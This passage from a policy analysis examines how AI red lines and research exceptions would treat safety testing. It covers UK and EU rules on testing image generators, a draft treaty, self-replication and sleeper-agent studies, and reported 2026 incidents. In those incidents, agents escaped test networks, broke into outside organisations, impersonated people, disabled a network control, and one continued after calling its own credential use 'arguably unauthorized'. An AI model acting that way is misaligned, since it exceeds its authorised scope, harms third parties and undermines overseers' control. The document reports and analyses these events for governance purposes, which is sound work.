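The disclosure rules that apply depend on how the novelist uses the dialogue. She may print it in her novel without a label, because the rule for published text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest. If a studio makes an audiobook that imitates a real actor's voice, the recording contains a deepfake, and listeners must be able to find that out. If she puts the character into an online game, the provision for fictional works doesn't remove the need to tell players that it is an AI.

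The difficult case is a game in which players must guess which characters are human. A notice on each AI character would ruin the game, while a general notice that some characters are AI might not give players enough information. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on Article 50, which would be the natural place to address this case.

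A separate rule requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a way computers can read, and it has no exception for fiction. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the amendments give providers until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems already on sale before 2 August. An invisible mark doesn't interrupt a story, so novelists and film-makers have little reason to object.

### Testing for images of child abuse

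In British law, making an indecent image of a child is a crime even if the image is computer-generated. Someone who asks an image generator for such a picture to test its safeguards may therefore commit the offence if the safeguards fail. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether their models could produce such images, or took a significant legal risk by doing so. Developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

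The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child abuse in 2025. The percentage increase in the factsheet implies that the charity found 13 in 2024. The factsheet blames people who adapt ordinary models to produce such material, so the lack of a testing exception didn't cause the rise. But it did stop honest developers from checking how easily their own models would produce the same material.

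#### The British licence to test

On 12 November 2025, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson announced amendments to a crime bill then before Parliament. The bill already included a narrower power to authorise the testing of image generators. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the amended power would also cover extreme pornography, non-consensual sexual images, and other child-abuse material such as advice on grooming.

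Parliament passed the bill, and sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which contain the power, have been in force since 29 June 2026. They don't protect any tester by themselves. Protection depends on several steps:

1. Ministers draft regulations that create a defence, and both Houses of Parliament approve them.
2. The Secretary of State authorises particular people or organisations to test, and may attach conditions.
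3. An authorised tester can rely on the defence for work that investigates whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or that tests whether it can do so.
4. If a tester breaks the conditions, the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations may also make the breach a crime punishable with a fine.

Until ministers have completed the first two steps, a company that runs the test takes the same legal risk as in 2025.

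The government left the details to regulations because the technical conditions would have to change as AI does and because ministers wanted to approve new testers quickly. Parliament therefore votes on the rules but not on who receives an authorisation. In the Lords debate of 27 November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards".

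The power also covers possession. The Beijing list doesn't settle whether anyone may keep a model that turns out to be over a red line. The same Act makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimised to produce child-abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the factsheet, the testing defence can allow approved organisations to hold such models, for example to find out what they can do. The landmine treaty similarly permits keeping a few mines for training, but under the Act an official outside the testing organisation decides who may keep the models. This outside approval would also answer the objection raised at the Athens Roundtable that companies too easily claim a good purpose, because an applicant's claim alone isn't enough.

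The government chooses who gets a testing licence, so a researcher who has criticised ministers or a large technology company must trust it to be fair. The regulations may also impose fees, which would burden a small charity more than they would Google. The Act permits testing but doesn't require any developer to do it, so nobody has to apply.

#### The EU ban from 2 December 2026

The EU added two bans to Article 5 in 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the bans apply from 2 December. They weren't in the Commission's original proposal. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an account by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces them to the member states' negotiating position of March 2026 and a parallel demand from the European Parliament.

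One ban covers systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Consent is part of the rule, as it is for medical experiments, so a developer needs no research exemption to test the safeguards on photographs of an adult colleague who has agreed.

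Consent can't work for images of children, so the second ban instead allows a "without right" defence under national law. The phrase comes from a 2011 directive that required EU countries to criminalise producing or possessing child-abuse images "without right". The directive leaves countries free to allow defences for purposes such as medicine or science. The new ban therefore leaves room for testing, but each of the 27 countries decides how much. EU legislators did not create a licence like the British one, and a company that could lawfully test in one country might commit a crime by running the same test in another.

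The exemption for testing before release doesn't solve this. Under Article 2(8), a developer who checks an unreleased image generator is outside the AI Act, including the new ban. But the criminal law on child-abuse images still applies, and that was also the obstacle in Britain. Outside researchers are in a worse position because they usually test systems already on the market. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) explains that the ban covers using a system as well as selling it. These researchers therefore have to rely on national law for protection from both the ban and criminal liability.

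The ban also gives companies a stronger reason to test. Under the amendments, a provider may be liable if the prohibited output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of its system, even if the provider never intended it. The European Parliament describes adequate technical safeguards as the way to stay on the market, and a provider would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate without trying to get past them. Yet legislators left it to national criminal law to decide whether anyone may run such tests.

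### The Council of Europe convention and national bans

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty sets general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not list prohibited systems. Countries must consider for themselves whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

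Article 3 of the convention excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This limit depends on whom the experiment could affect, while those in the AI Act depend on the researcher's purpose or the date of release. In Case B, the institute's isolated network would keep the self-copying test outside the convention. If the network had a working internet connection, the convention could cover the test even if the model never used the connection.

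This exemption would be a good starting point for a red-lines treaty, with two reservations. The convention exempts researchers from general duties, whereas a red line would forbid a specific act, and negotiators might hesitate to attach such a flexible exemption to a strict ban. Each government also makes the first judgement about whether its own tests could harm anyone, and it may leave national security activities out of the convention. The negotiators also did not represent the whole world. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) count eleven non-member states that took part, five of them Latin American and none African, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

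The same working paper is the best evidence on how national rules compare with the proposed red lines. Its authors read the laws, bills, guidance and strategies of 20 jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, Britain, India, Brazil and Nigeria. They found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI:

| Target of the prohibition | Number | Share in binding law |
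|---|---|---|
| What people do with a system | 90 | About half |
| What a system can do | 24 | About a fifth |
| A harmful outcome | 13 | Not given |

None of the prohibitions takes effect at a set level of capability. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking ability. The study did not cover military uses. Schwab and colleagues conclude that negotiators would have little national practice to draw on in the areas of greatest danger. They observe that capabilities can be tested before release, whereas a ban on a use can normally be enforced only after someone has broken it.

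Schwab and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast with the Global Call. Only two of the Call's ten examples are plain capability bans, so their description of the campaign as built around capabilities fits the Beijing list better. One of the paper's authors works at The Future Society, which helped to organise the campaign.

Countries also describe the same danger in ways that would have different effects on testing. On loss of control, the authors found four approaches:

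- In the United Arab Emirates, ethics guidance states categorically that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people.
- The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-copying and for a way to switch a system off in real time.
- India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions that a system would otherwise take autonomously.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits companies not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

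The Indian rule would fit Case C because the company has approved the break-in, though the company might have to approve each critical step. The Emirati rule would be awkward for anyone who deliberately builds a deceptive model to test whether evaluators can catch it. A treaty that only combined existing national rules would treat authorised tests inconsistently.

The prohibitions closest to "under any circumstances" are the least likely to specify a way of detecting violations. Of the 39 absolute bans in the survey, 27 specify none. Many are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints or ordinary police work. Conditional bans more often belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors. The staff who decide on exceptions can usually check for violations too, though this pattern doesn't prove that exceptions make a ban easier to enforce.

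### A draft treaty that restricts research

The EU and the Council of Europe both exempt research from rules aimed mainly at products. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), does roughly the opposite. It restricts research but lets people keep using the AI they already have. It would postpone AI that is substantially better than humans at every mental task until someone knows how to build it safely, which could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the agreement.

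The draft limits the amount of computing used to train a model, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the upper limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. To enforce the limits, countries would locate the world's AI chips and inspect how people use them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site.

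Limiting computing power wouldn't be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of it. Article VIII of the draft treaty therefore also restricts research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. It divides this research into controlled work, which needs oversight, and prohibited work. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, since monitoring electricity use wouldn't detect an idea for a better algorithm.

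The boundary between the two categories could change after the treaty took effect. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues kept the number of governments needed for a change small so that the rules could keep up with the science. Other countries could join the council later, but until then they would be bound by decisions they had no vote on. The chemical weapons treaty gives its members more say, because changes to its lists of controlled chemicals can be put to all of them.

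#### Cases B and D under the MIRI draft

The draft has no red line on self-copying, and running a model isn't training it, so the institute in Case B would break no rule by telling a model to copy itself. If the institute needed a large cluster, it would have to work at a monitored site, which would also give it independent witnesses. Preparing the model is more likely to cause a problem, because evaluators often improve the software around a model, or train it further, to find out the most it can do. A method that made the model much better at long tasks might count as controlled or even prohibited research, although its purpose was to test for danger. The institute would also have far fewer new models to test, since companies could no longer train any above the upper limit.

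Case D fails under the MIRI draft for two reasons. The laboratory's model proposes changes to the training method, which is the kind of research the draft restricts. Its successor would also almost certainly need more than 10²⁴ operations to compete with today's best systems. The staff's reviews and signatures would make no difference, although they decide the case under the Beijing wording. Scher and colleagues don't trust human approval by the developer because they think no developer currently knows how to make such a system safe.

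#### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of their proposed agreement. Society would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also concede that the agreement creates some openings for authoritarian governments, though in their opinion fewer than the present course does. They admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. That was still true a year later, when President Trump rejected global controls on AI at the United Nations.

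Limits on research are harder to enforce than limits on chips. The draft allows anyone to own a small cluster, and a talented team could test many ideas on one. Governments would have to agree on which experiments on algorithms are dangerous, though they have never settled where biological research ends and weapons development begins. To find the dangerous experiments, they would have to question scientists about unpublished ideas. A fixed limit on computing also weakens over time, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, because better algorithms make a model of any given size more capable.

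The restrictions could also slow the safety research they are meant to make time for. Safety researchers study how models learn, and understanding this better often leads to better models. A method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful. The category of controlled research would partly solve this problem, because the technical body could approve such projects. But it would have to judge each one, and scientists unsure of the outcome might choose other topics. Wernick and Meding have a similar fear that European researchers will stop publishing models.

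Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on far smaller risks. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand might still support the halt, given the stakes, but would want much better evidence that the prohibited research was dangerous and that the controls would work.

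## Safety tests and incidents under a ban without exceptions

For years, laboratories have run tests that a red line would forbid if read literally. In 2026, several tests ended with AI agents attacking organisations that had no part in the tests. A ban without exceptions looks too strict when experiments stay inside the laboratory, but the attacks make a general exception for research look too loose.

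### Copying on command

The closest real equivalent of Case B, the self-copying test, took place at Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave two models that anyone can download, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the software needed to run commands on a computer. They told each system to replicate itself on the local machine and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a second, separate copy was running at the end and could do what the original did. The system built on Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials, and the one built on Alibaba's in nine of ten. Neither system refused in any trial.

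OpenAI and Google had reported that their stronger models could not copy themselves. The Fudan team preferred downloadable models because a system that relies on a company's servers can't make an independent copy of itself. The copy would stop working if the company switched the servers off.

The paper's title overstates what the trials showed. The researchers told the system to copy itself and started it in the folder that held its own files. It didn't have to steal the files, pay for a computer or hide from anyone, which are probably the hard parts of a real escape. In another scenario, a system copied itself to avoid a shutdown, but only because the researchers had added code that told it to. They also ran only ten trials per model. Still, the systems did copy themselves, and a second Fudan paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*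 (2025), reported that 11 of the 32 systems it covered could do so.

Whether the two original systems crossed the Beijing line on self-copying depends on what "assistance" means. Pan and colleagues call the copying unassisted because nobody intervened once a trial had begun. But they supplied the hardware, the software and the instruction, which a lawyer could call assistance. If the researchers are right, every other copy of the two models, which they say millions of developers use, also crossed the line. A literal ban would then have required a worldwide recall of both models because of one university experiment.

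The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, split self-replication into smaller tasks. Its *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) gave models 86 of these, such as obtaining computing power or keeping a copy running for a long time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. AISI still judged that none of the five models it tested was a credible threat, because they struggled with identity checks and with staying in operation. In December 2025 it reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%.

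Testing the parts of a forbidden act separately suits a ban on behaviour, since the model never completes the act. The second Fudan paper points out that such tests can miss a capability. Earlier evaluations had tested sub-tasks and had not found that current systems could replicate, whereas the Fudan team ran the whole sequence and found that some could. Dividing the test doesn't help under a capability ban, because a model that passes every part is probably "able to" do the whole.

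### Models trained to deceive

Researchers also build deceptive models on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models at Anthropic to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training designed to provoke and correct it taught some models to hide it better. A developer who relied on those methods would have had false confidence in the model's safety. It's hard to see how anyone could have learned this without first making a deceptive model.

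Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran a test closer to the blind trial that might violate the Beijing red line on deception. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and gave it to four teams who didn't know the aim. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK institute (AISI), one group trained some models to underperform on tests, and a second group could not reliably tell which ones. The Beijing line on deception covers misleading regulators, and AISI, though not a regulator, is about the closest Britain has to one for advanced AI. If the hidden skills had concerned weapons or hacking, the institute would have built and held a prohibited system.

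These experiments put no outsiders at risk, so they are the easiest case for an exception. However, they don't show what deception would look like in a model that developed it unprompted, and a detector that works on planted deception may miss deception that arises naturally.

### The break-ins of July 2026

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work because they would have hidden what the models could do. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had escaped the isolated test network and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's reconstruction in a later technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the platform's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

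OpenAI had authorised the test, but only inside its own network. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes actions "no human directed". One agent wrote in its reasoning log that using a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. Hugging Face had not agreed to any of this, and learned of the intrusion by detecting it. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical review told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On that account, an exception for actions taken without bad intent would have covered the attack.

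The disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular.

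The three models behaved differently when there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems belonged to a real company but continued, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 reasoned that a public software registry was part of the exercise and published a malicious package there, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents can't show that newer models behave better. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

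The two firms describe the limits of the test differently. Anthropic says its prompt set no limits on where to look for the target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which covers the case where a fictional company shared its name with a real web address, says the instructions listed the internal addresses where the target was. Both accounts could be true. If the listed addresses defined the scope, the model exceeded its permission. If nothing defined it, the testers had in effect given permission for systems they didn't own. A written exception for authorised testing would need a rule for tests with unclear scope, because "authorised" could describe either version.

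AISI's own incident is the hardest to excuse as a technical accident, because the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it did this so that they could download tools and the test would resemble a real attack. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of these. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused.

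AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world. It had never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. It informed GitHub, where much of this happened, after the event but before publishing its report. A treaty that let governments license testers would not have prevented any of this, because the tester was itself a government body.

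### The same behaviour with and without consent

In an October 2026 episode, the outsider neither agreed nor refused at first but later consented, which allows an unusual comparison. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, was studying how agents react to an impossible task. It told them never to give up and asked them for the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI.

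On 20 October about 40 AI agents began probing Epoch AI's website. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* counts 36,411 requests in three hours, as well as 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch's staff. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not verified this. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) says the agents reached no private data. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted it should have asked permission first.

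The two organisations moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents reached the real one again. From 26 October Epoch agreed to further tests, knowing the agents could reach the internet. The agents sent more than 65,000 requests and impersonated people again. Their conduct had hardly changed, but under a rule based on the owner's permission it was now lawful, at least on Epoch's own site. Epoch couldn't consent for anyone else, such as the outside web-reading service that one agent had used to get around a block.

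| Test | Who approved it | Where the approval applied | Did the affected outsider consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan self-copying | The researchers | Their own machines | No outsider affected |
| OpenAI, July | OpenAI | An isolated network | No |
| Anthropic, from April | Anthropic and Irregular | A simulated network | No |
| AISI, July | AISI | A simulated network, with internet access for tools | No |
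| Trajectory Labs, 20 October | Trajectory Labs | Unclear | No |
| Trajectory Labs, from 26 October | Trajectory Labs and Epoch | Epoch's website | Yes, for its own site |

### What each rule would have changed

A ban that applied before testing might have spared Hugging Face, but only if somebody had known the model was over the red line. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find that out. If hacking tests had been forbidden, OpenAI would still have had the model, and the trouble had already started in ordinary training. On 8 May an agent that couldn't open files linked in a spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through an internal server. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing file of protein data, left a note on the server asking other agents for it.

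A rule against release or deployment would not have covered the worst incident, because the model that drove it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Global Call's cyber example, which uses the phrase "uncontrolled release", would cover the incident only if an escape counts as a release.

A loose exception for research has the opposite fault. It would have excused every one of these tests, because they all had a genuine research purpose. The standard from the whaling case would be stricter, because it asks whether the design is reasonable for the stated aim. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. An evaluator could have limited how long agents worked on such problems, or let them give up. Under the same standard, Trajectory Labs would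 have to explain why an impossible task needed a live website.

AISI later studied some of the same behaviour in simulations, without exposing anyone. It reported on 28 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in the simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web, Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Being able to test this in simulation makes it harder to argue that open internet access is necessary. The counter-argument is that a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently outside it. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how to weigh the benefits of internet access in testing against its risks.

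The evaluators' changes since then have all been voluntary. AISI says staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. OpenAI is building more isolated test environments. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026), and recommends strict isolation even for experiments unrelated to hacking. Any treaty would also need to define "isolated", since OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated" in the same post that disclosed the escape. When Trajectory Labs put agents in an environment with no network, the agents disabled a mock control on the connection in all three complete runs.

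### How complete the record is

Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research independently investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that it involved roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate. But according to METR (2026), OpenAI set the dates they could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from their review. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment.

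Companies' reviews of their own systems also miss incidents. In September Anthropic disclosed another breach, which happened in January but came to light only in August, after the first review, according to a Reuters report carried in ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, found traces on a public web-scanning service of agents at work from at least 6 March, two months before the incidents then known. Cable, Chiu and colleagues link some of this activity to OpenAI in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026). A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), they described two failed hacking attempts on government sites and found no case where agents obtained non-public data. An outsider who finds such traces usually can't tell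 whether they come from a test, let alone whether anyone approved it.

The disclosed rates don't measure how often agents go wrong in everyday use. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006 and AISI found ten among 122, but Anthropic searched a large archive of different tests, while AISI ran a single difficult challenge with open internet access. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone unauthorised, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran them, so a ban on behaviour might not cover the event. OpenAI suspects that training meant to protect models from manipulation was the cause.

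### Human approval when models do the research

Case D, in which a model does much of the work of building its successor, is now ordinary practice. In June 2026, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude, supervised by people, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure, so the figure depends partly on Claude's judgement of itself.

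OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while "people still set our research priorities". According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, a person still had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

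On these figures both companies probably still meet the "assistance" half of the Beijing condition, because people choose the goals and rescue the agents. It is more doubtful that they meet the "explicit human approval" half. The Beijing signatories attached it to a system's copying or improving itself, so it most naturally means approval of a particular improvement, such as a training run with a known set of changes. A manager who signs off a research programme in January has not explicitly approved a training method that a model proposes in June. Signing off each training run would be enough if the person who signs understands what has changed, but that gets harder as the volume of changes grows. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #190*, says Anthropic now produces so much code that it built its own replacement for GitHub to manage it.

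A decision that looks informed can still go wrong, as happened at OpenAI. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the company's research network. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using a server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents therefore continued with what was formally human approval, and the attack on Hugging Face followed two weeks later. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so a technical lock that keeps a model from starting a training run may not hold.

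A regulator judging whether human approval was genuine would want to know how often and why reviewers reject a model's proposals. None of the companies' figures on automated research measures this.
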